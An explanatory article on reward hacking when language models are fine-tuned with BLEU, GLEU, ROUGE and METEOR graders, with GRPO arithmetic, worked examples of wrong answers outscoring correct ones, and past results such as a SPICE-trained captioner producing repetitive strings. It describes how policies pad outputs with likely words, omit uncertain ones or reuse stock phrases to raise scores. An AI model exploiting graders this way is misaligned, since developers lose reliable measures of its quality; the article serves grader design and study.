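# Gaming text-similarity, partial-credit and weighted composite rewards

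## Graders that compare answers with a reference, and what it means to game them

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a general language model to a narrower job, such as summarizing contracts or pulling names and dates out of letters. The developer supplies prompts and a grader, a function that takes the model's output and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1. Training then makes the outputs that scored high more likely.

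Many graders measure how close an output comes to a reference answer for the prompt, often one written by an expert. They may count the words the two share, give partial credit, or combine several scores in a weighted sum. These graders are fast and cheap to run, and they can score free-form text, which often can't be marked simply right or wrong. But each of these scores can rise without the answers getting better, which engineers call reward hacking, or gaming the reward.

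Supervised fine-tuning, the older method, trains the model to reproduce the reference answer word for word. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the reference is given only to the grader, and the model is trained on the grader's score. Training therefore doesn't target any quality of the reference that the score fails to measure.

### From prompt to update

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, because they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The Amazon Web Services manual page *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes the training loop. The policy generates several responses to each prompt in the customer's data. Each response is a *rollout*, and the rollouts for one prompt form a *group*. A reward function scores every rollout, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the scores to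 update the model's weights. The loop runs until the data run out or the customer stops the job.

GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each rollout with its own group. Let rᵢ be the score of rollout i, and let m and s be the mean and the standard deviation of the scores in its group. The *advantage* of the rollout is then

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

The update raises the probability of a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of one with a negative advantage, and it does so more strongly the larger the advantage is. (The full algorithm also limits how far one step can move the policy. That doesn't affect the arithmetic here.)

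If four rollouts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, their mean is 0.5 and their differences from it are −0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.5. The squared differences average 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.3. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training pushes the policy toward the last rollout and away from the other three.

The two answers that scored 0.4 received partial credit, but training still made them less likely because their group's average was higher. In a group where the other three rollouts scored 0, the same 0.4 would have an advantage of +1.73. Only differences within a group have any effect. Adding 0.2 to every score, or doubling every score, leaves the advantages unchanged.

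A group with equal scores therefore changes nothing, since every rollout has the mean score. (In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to s so that the computer doesn't divide zero by zero.) The main argument for partial credit is that a pass/fail grader gives 0 to every rollout on a hard prompt, which wastes the compute used on them. OpenAI's *Graders* advises developers to "produce a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", so that the optimizer can pick up small improvements. Consistent with the formula, AWS recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning if rewards are consistently zero, and says reinforcement fine-tuning may be unnecessary if they are already above 95 percent.

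Smooth scores have a drawback, though, because dividing by s can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose the four scores are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The last rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, slightly more than the perfect answer got in the first example. A score that compares wording will move by a hundredth whenever the wording changes, so nearly every group pushes the policy in some direction, even when all its answers are equally good or equally bad.

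Hosts don't always disclose which algorithm they run. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide for customers of its Foundry platform, covers graders, settings and training metrics but doesn't name an algorithm. AWS and Seekr, a smaller host, both name GRPO. GRPO is therefore the sensible algorithm to assume, although the numbers above may not hold exactly for a service that doesn't disclose its algorithm.

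### The scores on offer

OpenAI and Microsoft give developers almost the same set of graders. A *string check* returns 1 or 0 depending on whether the output equals or contains the reference. A *model grader* uses a second language model to score the output. A *Python grader* runs the developer's own code. A *text similarity* grader returns a number between 0 and 1 from one of the scores below. Their descriptions are based on the short ones in Microsoft's evaluation documentation.

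| Score | What it compares | Training reward at OpenAI and Microsoft? |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy match | Characters, by edit distance | Yes |
| BLEU | Shared runs of words (n-grams); common in translation | Yes |
| GLEU | Google's variant of BLEU, for single sentences | Yes |
| METEOR | Aligned words, with allowance for synonyms and paraphrase | Yes |
| ROUGE-1 to ROUGE-5 | Shared n-grams of one to five words | Yes |
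| ROUGE-L | The longest sequence of words common to both texts | Yes |
| Cosine | Vectors that an embedding model computes from the two texts | No, evaluation only |

OpenAI computes cosine similarity with its own embedding model and allows it only in evaluations, and Microsoft leaves it off the list of graders for training. The Python graders have no network access, so they can't call an outside embedding model. A developer who wants to use embedding similarity as a reward therefore needs a host with fewer restrictions, such as Amazon Bedrock, where the grading code runs as a separate cloud function and AWS only asks customers to minimize calls to outside services.

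Developers combine graders by writing a formula. At OpenAI and Microsoft, it goes in the `calculate_output` field, which accepts the four arithmetic operations, powers, and functions such as `min`, `max`, `floor` and `log`. In one OpenAI example, the model has to return a person's name and email address. A fuzzy match scores the name, a string check scores the email, and the formula is `(name + email) / 2`, so an output with the wrong email can still earn up to 0.5. The name grader has a pass threshold of 0.9, but OpenAI describes its contribution as running from 0 to 1, so the threshold apparently doesn't turn scores below 0.9 into zero. Developers who assume it does will unintentionally reward misspellings.

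Microsoft's example averages a BLEU score on a summary with a string check on a label. Seekr has customers assign weights that must sum to 1.0, and by default reserves 10 percent of the reward for using the right output format. Weighted sums like these can push training toward whichever term is easiest to raise. Developers can also enter a product or a minimum in the formula field, but the examples in the documentation are averages.

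### Where the services stand in December 2026

OpenAI announced on May 7, 2026, that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, according to *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), from the technology blog Digital Matters. The software company Tessl says that organizations new to fine-tuning lost access first, then customers who had not run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, with everyone else to follow by January 2027. OpenAI has since moved the deadline for new training jobs from January 6, 2027, to December 15, 2026, in a notice that Digital Matters quotes in *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

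Reinforcement fine-tuning probably ended before the December deadline. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, and for customers' fine-tuned versions of it. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement learning. If that is right, OpenAI's customers have had no model to train this way since late October.

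Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, is keeping reinforcement fine-tuning available for longer. By mid-2026 it offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 by invitation. Under the retirement schedule Microsoft had published by then, the base o4-mini retired on October 16, 2026, but existing customers can keep training it until at least April 16, 2027. Since the base model retired, new customers can use reinforcement fine-tuning only on GPT-5, and only if Microsoft invites them.

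Elsewhere, reinforcement fine-tuning services have moved to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon's Bedrock service added support for them in February 2026 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Bedrock customers could train three models that spring: Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. A month later, Amazon added twelve open-weight models to SageMaker AI, its other machine-learning platform (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Two other hosts, Thinking Machines Lab (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026) and Together AI (*Together Post-Training*), supply the hardware and let customers write the training loop themselves, including the rewards.

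OpenAI is phasing out its set of graders, but customers who write their own reward functions can still use the same scores anywhere. Free libraries compute BLEU and ROUGE in a few lines of Python.

### What counts as gaming

OpenAI describes "grader hacking" as a model learning to exploit weaknesses in a grader. OpenAI's test for this is whether the model scores high with the grader but poorly with human experts. The company is describing graders that are language models, but the test works for any grader.

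To define gaming more exactly, let R be the grader's score for an output and Q the quality the developer built the grader to measure, such as the mark a careful expert would give. Gaming has occurred between two points in training if the average R over the policy's outputs has risen and the average Q has not. If the average reward goes from 0.45 to 0.60 to 0.75 over a run while expert marks go from 0.40 to 0.55 to 0.50, the first half of the run was learning and the second half was gaming. The definition doesn't require the model to intend anything, and it applies to a stretch of training rather than a single answer.

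A little algebra shows when to expect it. Imagine an idealized update that multiplies the probability of each output by 1 + ηA, where A is the advantage and η a small step size. For one prompt, with a large group, the averages then change as follows:

change in average reward = η × s(R)

change in average quality = η × ρ × s(Q)

Over the policy's outputs, s(R) and s(Q) are the standard deviations of score and quality, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. The reward goes up whenever the scores vary, but quality goes up only if ρ is positive. If ρ is zero or negative, the step is gaming by the definition above.

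Suppose the reference answer to a question about a lease is "The tenant must give 60 days' notice." The wrong output "The tenant must give 90 days' notice" shares six of the reference's seven words, while the correct output "Sixty days" shares at most one. If a policy's outputs for this prompt are mostly of these two kinds, a score that counts shared words has a negative ρ, and training on it makes the wrong answer more common.

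Ordinary errors can look like gaming. A policy that answers "90 days" because it misread the clause has made an honest error, and it might have made the same one under any grader. Such answers count as gaming only if they become more frequent because the grader rewards them. Checking this requires comparing the policy before and after training, or comparing two policies trained with different graders.

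A model grader's scores can be noisy, with the same answer getting 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next. Microsoft calls such graders "flexible but nondeterministic" and recommends code where a developer needs repeatable scores. Noise wastes training steps, because in a group of equally good answers, dividing by s makes it as large as a real difference in quality. But the noise is random in sign, so its effects largely cancel over many groups. Text-similarity graders give the same output the same score every time, so when they over-reward a feature such as length or a stock phrase, the effects accumulate.

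A score can be inaccurate but harmless. Suppose the true qualities of four rollouts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. If the grader returns half of each, the advantages don't change. If it instead returns 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, the two middling answers get an advantage of about +0.47 when they should get −0.33, but the best answer still gets the strongest push upward and the worst the strongest push downward. Whenever a score puts the outputs in the right order, ρ can't be negative, and training will be slower than it could be but won't make the answers worse. This may explain many of the successes with crude rewards.

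A grader has to rank correctly the outputs that the policy actually produces, and training changes those outputs. A developer can test a grader on a hundred answers from the untrained model, find that it ranks them well, and still end up with a gamed reward a thousand steps later, on outputs that didn't exist at the time of the test.

The usual charts of training and validation reward won't reveal this kind of gaming, because the same grader produces both numbers. A policy that has learned to pad its answers with words from the usual references will pad them on the validation prompts too, and both rewards will rise. Microsoft tells customers to watch the average reward on both sets of prompts and to suspect reward hacking if the two diverge. AWS describes a similar pattern, in which training reward rises and validation reward falls, but calls it overfitting, which is a more accurate name.

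## How BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE are computed and which outputs they overpay

BLEU, GLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are *overlap scores*, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with its reference answer. METEOR also uses a list of synonyms. Otherwise the scores don't depend on what the words mean, which is why the wrong notice period in the lease example would outscore the right one.

Suppose a model answers questions about hospital instructions, and one reference answer is "the patient should not take aspirin before surgery". Here are three possible outputs:

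- "the patient should take aspirin before surgery", which is dangerously wrong
- "aspirin must be stopped ahead of the operation", which is correct
- "surgery before aspirin take not should patient the", which is the reference backwards

The table shows how many n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) each sentence contains and how many of each output's n-grams also occur in the reference.

| Length of n-gram | Reference | Without "not" | Correct paraphrase | Reversed |
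|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7, of which 7 match | 8, of which 2 match | 8, of which 8 match |
| 2 words | 7 | 6, of which 5 match | 7, of which 0 match | 7, of which 0 match |
| 3 words | 6 | 5, of which 3 match | 6, of which 0 match | 6, of which 0 match |
| 4 words | 5 | 4, of which 1 matches | 5, of which 0 match | 5, of which 0 match |
| Total | 26 | 22, of which 16 match | 26, of which 2 match | 26, of which 8 match |

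The wrong answer, which leaves out "not", still matches every reference n-gram that doesn't contain that word. The correct answer shares only the words "aspirin" and "the" with the reference.

All the scores build on two ratios. *Precision* is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the output, and *recall* is the number of matches divided by the number in the reference. For single words, the wrong answer has a precision of 7/7 and a recall of 7/8.

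### BLEU

Researchers at IBM developed BLEU as a cheap way to compare translation systems. It multiplies an average precision by a penalty for short outputs:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the precisions for n-grams of one to four words, and the fourth root of their product is their geometric mean. BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c and r are the numbers of words in the output and the reference.

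The answer without "not" has precisions of 7/7, 5/6, 3/5 and 1/4. Their product is 0.125, whose fourth root is 0.595. The answer is one word shorter than the reference, so BP is exp(1 − 8/7) = 0.867, and BLEU is 0.867 × 0.595 = 0.52.

BLEU's designers expected people to try to trick it. Under plain precision, an output that repeated "aspirin" eight times would score 8/8 on single words, even if the reference contained the word only once. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it appears in the reference, which cuts the score to 1/8. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes clipping as a guard against "cheating" by repetition. The brevity penalty (BP) guards against very short outputs. Every n-gram in "take aspirin before surgery" matches, but the output has four words and the reference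 has eight, so BP is exp(1 − 8/4) and the score is only 0.37.

A recall term would also have penalized short outputs, but recall is a poor fit for BLEU because BLEU allows several reference translations with different wording. Papineni and colleagues point out that a good translation uses only one of the possible words for something, so an output that used them all would have high recall but be a bad translation. Having several references also gives a paraphrase more chances to match. OpenAI's text-similarity grader takes a single reference string, so an answer phrased differently has no other reference to match.

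### Why BLEU misbehaves on single sentences

The correct paraphrase has no two-word match, so p₂ is 0. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so the paraphrase gets a BLEU of 0, as does the reversed sentence. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, give this as the reason that BLEU scores for individual sentences "can be meaningless".

The problem mostly goes away over a whole test set, because BLEU adds up the counts from all the sentences before dividing. If the test set consisted of the wrong answer and the correct paraphrase, the pooled precisions would be 9/15, 5/13, 3/11 and 1/9, and BLEU would be 0.27. The paraphrase would lower the score without reducing it to zero. A grader in reinforcement fine-tuning can't pool counts this way because it must score each rollout separately.

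Very short answers fare even worse. Lee, Li and colleagues wrote the BLEU function in NLTK, a free Python library for language processing (*Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*). By default, the function scores an exact copy of a two-word reference at practically zero, because two words contain no three-word or four-word sequences. A setting changes the weights for outputs shorter than four words, but developers have to turn it on.

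The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which replaces the zero counts with small positive values. NLTK offers several methods, and they give different scores. Adding 0.1 to each zero count gives the paraphrase a score of 0.03, while adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of every precision except p₁ gives it 0.17. The reversed sentence scores higher under both methods, with 0.05 and 0.23, because it has four times as many matching words. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used smoothing to avoid zeros when training current language models with BLEU as the reward. OpenAI doesn't document whether its BLEU grader uses smoothing.

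These zeros can lead GRPO to reinforce a wrong answer and penalize correct ones. Suppose three rollouts in a group are correct paraphrases that score 0, and the fourth is the reference answer with "not" removed, which scores 0.52. The wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.73, and the correct ones get −0.58 each.

### Google's GLEU and the GLEU for grammar correction

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) introduced GLEU, a simplified version of BLEU, as a reward for single sentences. GLEU pools all n-grams of one to four words, computes precision and recall from the totals, and takes the smaller of the two. Since both have the number of matching n-grams as their numerator, this is the same as dividing the matches by the n-gram total of the output or the reference, whichever is larger, which is how NLTK computes it.

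The answer without "not" has 16 n-grams that match the reference. It contains 22 n-grams in total and the reference contains 26. GLEU divides the matches by the larger total, so the score is 16/26 = 0.62. The reversed sentence scores 8/26 = 0.31 and the correct paraphrase 2/26 = 0.08. A single matching word is enough for a positive score, so GLEU avoids the zeros that BLEU can give single sentences, but it still ranks the correct paraphrase last.

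GLEU is also symmetrical, so swapping the output and the reference doesn't change the score. If the reference said that the patient *should* take aspirin and the output inserted "not", the score would again be 0.62.

Another metric, GLEU, is for grammar correction, where most of a sentence should stay as it is. An overlap score therefore gives a high score to a system that changes nothing. For example, if the source sentence is "the patient should not takes aspirin before surgery" and the reference corrects "takes" to "take", a system that returns the source unchanged gets a BLEU of 0.50.

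The grammar-correction GLEU subtracts a penalty for n-grams that the output keeps from the source but the reference changes. In the version that *GLEU Without Tuning* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2016) recommends, the unchanged sentence has three matching three-word runs and three penalized ones, so precision is 0, which makes the score 0. Napoles and colleagues compared several metrics with a human ranking of the entries in a 2014 grammar-correction contest. Their GLEU correlated with the ranking at 0.55, and BLEU at −0.13.

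Both GLEU metrics derive from BLEU but otherwise share little except the name. Napoles and colleagues mention a third GLEU, from 2007, for judging fluency. OpenAI labels its hosted grader "Google BLEU", which identifies it as Google's version. This version doesn't take the source text as input, so it can't penalize copying from it. A developer who picks "gleu" to fine-tune a proofreading model may well expect that penalty.

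### ROUGE

ROUGE comes from research on summarization, where the main worry was that a summary would leave things out. It began as a recall score, and its name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. Most software now also reports precision and the *F-score*, which is the harmonic mean of the two. If m n-grams match, and the output and reference contain c and r n-grams, then

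F = 2m / (c + r)

ROUGE-1 applies this to single words. The answer without "not" scores 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.93, the correct paraphrase scores 2 × 2 / (8 + 8) = 0.25, and the reversed sentence scores 1.0, the maximum, because ROUGE-1 ignores word order.

ROUGE-2 counts pairs of words, ROUGE-3 counts runs of three, and so on. A single changed word lowers the score more when the runs are longer. The answer without "not" falls from 0.93 on ROUGE-1 to 0.77 on ROUGE-2 and 0.22 on ROUGE-4. It scores 0 on ROUGE-5, because every five-word run in the reference contains "not". But ROUGE-5 still doesn't rank the correct paraphrase above it, because the paraphrase scores 0 on ROUGE-2 and every longer version.

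ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. All seven words of the wrong answer are in the right order, so it scores 0.93 again. No two words of the reversed sentence are in their original order, so the longest common subsequence is one word and the score is 2 × 1 / 16 = 0.125. The correct paraphrase gets the same score as the reversed sentence, because it puts "aspirin" before "the" and the reference has them the other way round.

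The hosts don't disclose whether their graders report ROUGE precision, recall or F-score. OpenAI's guide says only that the grader "computes the ROUGE score", and its API reference lists the options by name without specifying the measure. Microsoft's *Textual similarity evaluators* calls ROUGE "recall-oriented", but that may only repeat part of the metric's full name. The best clue is that OpenAI makes a package called rouge-score available to developers who write their own Python graders. That package returns all three measures, and people who quote a single ROUGE figure usually mean the F-score, so the F-score is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for the hosted grader.

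A developer can find out whether a ROUGE-1 grader returns recall, precision or an F-score by using it to score the aspirin sentence without "not" against the reference. A result of 0.875 means recall, 1.0 means precision and 0.93 means an F-score. This matters because a recall reward places no limit on length. OpenAI's fine-tuning service has a function for testing a grader on one example.

Even packages that report ROUGE-L as an F-score don't all compute it the same way, so their scores may not be comparable. One implementation on Hugging Face, for a standard image-captioning test, sets the beta parameter to 1.2, which gives recall more weight than precision.

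### METEOR

METEOR pairs up the individual words of the two texts. Each word can have at most one partner. The program looks first for identical words, then for words with the same stem, such as "computer" and "computers", and finally for synonyms. From the single-word precision P and recall R, Banerjee and Lavie compute

Fmean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

This is a harmonic mean with nine times as much weight on recall as on precision. METEOR then groups the matched words into *chunks*, which are stretches that are unbroken and in the same order in both texts. The more chunks there are, the more jumbled the output is. The final score is

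METEOR = Fmean × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matched words)³)

Under METEOR, the answer without "not" has seven matches in two chunks and scores 0.88. The reversed sentence has eight matches in eight chunks, the worst possible order, but it scores 0.50 because the penalty can't remove more than half the score. If the synonym list pairs "operation" with "surgery", the correct paraphrase has three matches and still scores only 0.19. "Must be stopped" and "should not take" don't match despite having the same meaning, because METEOR pairs only single words.

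(These figures use the formula from 2005. Later versions of METEOR have adjustable weights.)

These crude scores became standard because they are good at ranking whole systems, which is what they were designed to do. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human judgments of Chinese-to-English translations by three systems and two people, and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.99 for two groups of judges. Averaging over many sentences evens out chance differences in word choice. Banerjee and Lavie found that METEOR's correlation with human judgments was 0.96 for whole Chinese-to-English systems but only 0.33 for individual sentences from the same data.

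Training depends on the correlation between score and quality among outputs for the same prompt. At a correlation of 0.33, the idealized update would improve quality a third as fast as with a perfect grader. But the 0.33 figure is an average over the ordinary mistakes of translation systems from the early 2000s, and it may not hold for the outputs of a policy in training.

### When an extra word pays

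Padding is the easiest kind of gaming to analyze. Suppose a policy adds one word to an answer, and p is the probability that it matches a word in the reference that nothing else in the output has matched. On ROUGE-1, the expected score goes from 2m/(c + r) to 2(m + p)/(c + r + 1). That is an improvement if

(m + p)(c + r) > m(c + r + 1)

Subtracting m(c + r) from both sides leaves p(c + r) > m, so the extra word pays if

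p > m/(c + r) = F/2

At an F-score of 0.5, adding any word with more than a one-in-four chance of being in the reference raises the expected score, even if the word makes no sense where it is placed. The policy doesn't need to see the reference to benefit from this. If "patient" occurs in 60 percent of the reference answers in a dataset, adding it to outputs that lack it will raise the score on average, and training will make the word more common.

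The correct paraphrase has an F-score of 0.25, so adding a word raises its expected score if the word has more than a one in eight chance of matching the reference. Adding three keywords produces "aspirin must be stopped ahead of the operation patient before surgery", in which 5 of the 11 words match, and ROUGE-1 rises from 0.25 to 0.53. The threshold is lowest where the score is lowest, so the model has the most reason to pad on the hardest prompts and on those where it words things differently from the reference.

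By the same algebra, deleting a word raises the expected score if the word's chance of matching is below F/2, however important the word is. If a model at an F-score of 0.5 has to name a dose and its best guess is only 20 percent likely to be right, leaving the dose out gives a higher expected score. If "the" has a 60 percent chance of matching but the noun that should follow has only a 10 percent chance, the model scores best on average by writing "the" and stopping. This gives a simple explanation for answers that break off mid-phrase.

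Scores that weight recall more heavily have lower thresholds. With a weight of β² on recall, the F-score is (1 + β²)m/(c + β²r), and the same steps as before give a threshold of F/(1 + β²). METEOR's formula uses β² = 9.

| Score | An extra word pays if p is above | Threshold at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the score itself | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-1, F-score | F/2 | 0.25 |
| The same with beta = 1.2 | F/2.44 | 0.20 |
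| METEOR, before the word-order penalty | F/10 | 0.05 |
| Recall | 0 | 0 |

For ROUGE-L, p is the chance that the word matches in the right order, which is lower for a word added at random. METEOR's word-order penalty also reduces the gain from a stray keyword, because the keyword usually forms its own chunk.

### Which outputs each score overpays

Two more outputs complete the set. "The patient should not take aspirin" stops too early and doesn't mention surgery. "The patient should follow medical advice before surgery" is a stock answer that would fit almost any question about an operation. (The BLEU scores below are unsmoothed.)

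| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | GLEU | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "not" | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Correct paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reversed | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Stops too early | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Stock answer | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.61 |

**ROUGE-1** scores lists of likely words too highly, whatever their order. Clipping limits the credit for repeated words, so "aspirin" written eight times scores only 0.125. Each unmatched word also lowers the F-score, which discourages long lists.

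**ROUGE-2 and above** give word lists low scores, because words in a random order seldom form the right pairs. However, they give too much credit to stock phrases. "The patient should" earns two matching pairs whenever a reference begins that way, whatever comes next. Such phrases are more valuable when one author writes all the references for a dataset in one house style.

**ROUGE-L** penalizes scrambled word order but gives too much credit to outputs that omit words. A policy can skip any part of the reference, including a "not", and keep full credit for the rest. It also scores stopping early above guessing wrong. An output that leaves off the end of the aspirin sentence scores 0.86, but one that ends it with "after breakfast" scores 0.75.

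If the grader reports recall instead of an F-score, the policy can score well by copying text from the prompt. Suppose the reference sentence comes word for word from a 200-word letter in the prompt. A policy that returns the entire letter gets a recall of 1.0, but a ROUGE-1 F-score of 0.08 and GLEU and BLEU scores of about 0.03.

**BLEU** is harder to game than ROUGE-1 because word lists, repetition and bare fragments score poorly. It over-rewards long stock phrases, since a matching run of four words counts at all four n-gram lengths. The stock answer in the table scores 0 because its longest match is three words, but with add-1 smoothing it scores 0.35, twice as much as the correct paraphrase. Stopping early has little effect on the score. The version that breaks off after "aspirin" scores 0.72, and the one that continues to "after breakfast" scores 0.68. In tasks where the output should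 closely resemble the input, such as proofreading, BLEU over-rewards text copied from the source.

**GLEU** is the strictest about length. While the output is shorter than the reference, matches are divided by the reference's n-gram total, so a policy can add words up to the reference's length without lowering its score. Beyond that length, each new word adds four n-grams to the divisor, and an isolated keyword can match only one of them. If GLEU is already above 0.25, adding such a keyword therefore lowers the score, even if the keyword is certain to be in the reference.

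Phrases avoid this limit. A three-word phrase adds 12 n-grams to the total and can match 6 of them, so at a GLEU of 0.25, adding it raises the score on average if it occurs in more than half the references. An eight-word phrase adds 32 and can match 26, so it only needs to occur in more than 31 percent. Training on GLEU therefore gives a policy a strong incentive to learn whole sentences from the reference style and little incentive to scatter keywords. Like BLEU, GLEU also gives too high a score to a source sentence that the model has left uncorrected. The one with "takes" scores 0.62.

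**METEOR** gives some credit for synonyms, so it is a little fairer to paraphrases than the other metrics. It is also the F-type score that is easiest to raise by padding the output, and putting the words in the wrong order lowers the score by at most half. Because it weights recall heavily, it also rewards copying. A policy that returns the whole 200-word letter gets 0.29, while one that answers the question correctly in its own words gets 0.19.

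## What translation and summarization models did when trained on overlap scores

Neural text generators usually learn by predicting one word at a time. During training, the model is given the opening words of a reference translation or summary and predicts the next one. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the correct word. Researchers call this maximum-likelihood training, and supervised fine-tuning is a case of it. In the mid-2010s, they typically trained models this way and then evaluated them with BLEU or ROUGE, which the training did not use.

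Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, described two faults in training a model to predict the next word of a reference text. The first, which they called *exposure bias*, is that the model always continues a correct text in training but continues its own in use, so one bad word early on can lead to more. The second is that the loss is calculated word by word, while BLEU and ROUGE score whole outputs. Researchers can't simply use BLEU as the loss, because it isn't differentiable. A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves the output and its score unchanged, so researchers can't use the score to work out which way to adjust the weights.

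Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Ranzato and colleagues at Facebook used REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that samples an output and raises its probability if it scores above an estimate of the expected score, or lowers it if it scores below. GRPO, a later relative, uses the mean score of a group of sampled outputs as the estimate. They never got REINFORCE to work from an untrained model, because with about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, random outputs almost never get any reward. They therefore trained on likelihood first, then switched to training on the reward, starting with the last two or three words and working backwards until it covered the whole output.

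The scores, which papers in this field multiply by 100, rose on all three tasks. ROUGE-2 on news headlines rose from 13.01 to 16.22, BLEU on German-to-English translation from 17.74 to 20.73, and BLEU on image captions from 27.8 to 29.16.

Ranzato and colleagues scored their headlines with a metric they hadn't trained on, though they reported no human ratings. Training on ROUGE-2 lowered the headlines' BLEU from 8.16 to 5.80. Training on BLEU raised both scores, BLEU to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 to 15.1. Wordier headlines likely explain the drop in BLEU, because BLEU is based on precision, while their ROUGE-2 measured recall, which doesn't penalize length. They took the result as a reason to train on whatever metric the test uses. It is also an early sign that a model can raise one overlap score in ways that lower another.

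### Google's translation system

A year later, Google tried the idea on the neural system it was building for its translation service. Wu and colleagues first trained the model on likelihood until it stopped improving, which took six days on 96 graphics processors for English to French. They then refined it for about three more days with GLEU as the reward. For each sentence they sampled 15 translations and subtracted the mean score, as GRPO does. To keep training stable, they left some of the old objective in:

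objective = 0.017 × log-likelihood of the reference + expected GLEU

| System | BLEU before refinement | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|
| English to French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 |
| English to German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 |
| English to French, eight models combined | 40.35 | 41.16 |
| English to German, eight models combined | 26.20 | 26.30 |

Bilingual raters then scored French translations of 500 sentences side by side, from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The combined system got 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it, while human translations got 4.82.

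Wu and colleagues suggested three possible reasons: too few sentences, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a mismatch between BLEU and real quality. Their figures allow a rough check on the second. The raters gave the best phrase-based system, an older type with a BLEU of 37.0, a rating of 3.87. Before refinement, the neural system led it by about 0.18 rating points for each point of BLEU. At that rate, the refinement's gain of 0.81 BLEU points should have raised the rating by about 0.14. That difference could be too small to detect with 500 sentences, so the test can't settle whether BLEU was misleading, but it does make a large hidden improvement unlikely.

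Part of the BLEU gain was a real improvement, but Google's system could already get it from two corrections applied when searching for the best translation. One counters outputs that are too short, and the other counters leaving source words untranslated. With both switched off, refinement with reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. With the best settings for each model, it raised BLEU only from 31.4 to 32.2. The reward had apparently taught the model to translate the whole sentence, which the corrections already did with less computation. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because of the human ratings.

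### Image captions and grammar correction

Image captioning gave better results. The usual reward was CIDEr, an n-gram score designed for captions that gives more weight to rarer phrases. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), Liu, Zhu and colleagues trained the same captioning model on several rewards. With CIDEr alone, the CIDEr score rose from 0.947 to 0.995 and BLEU from 29.4 to 33.3, while METEOR fell from 0.251 to 0.249. They didn't have people rate the model trained on CIDEr alone.

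They did collect human ratings for models trained on two mixtures. One was a weighted sum of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The other, SPIDEr, gave equal weight to CIDEr and SPICE, which parses captions into objects and relations and compares those instead of the wording. Raters judged captions for 492 images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and rated 38 percent of the likelihood-trained model's captions better than "bad". The models trained on the mixtures both did significantly better, and the SPIDEr model beat the other by 4 percentage points despite scoring lower on every overlap metric.

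Training on SPICE alone failed, even though SPICE agreed with human judgment better than any other caption metric of the time. A model trained this way captioned a photo of a fire engine with a long string that ended "with a bus on the street in front of a bus on". SPICE hardly takes grammar into account, so repeating objects and relations barely lowered the score. This led Liu and colleagues to distinguish between giving good captions high scores and giving only good captions high scores. SPICE did the first but not the second, and the distinction applies to any grader. Tests of a metric on existing captions mostly check the first, but the second matters more for a reward because training pushes a policy toward whatever scores high.

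SPICE is also slow to compute. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) reported that CIDEr and SPIDEr gave the best overall results as rewards, and used CIDEr for most of its experiments because it was faster.

In grammar correction, human ratings rose along with an overlap reward. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on 720,000 pairs of learners' sentences and corrections. They gave it 600,000 updates on likelihood and another 600,000 with the grammar-correction GLEU as the reward, sampling 20 corrections per sentence. They compared it with a model of the same design trained only on likelihood.

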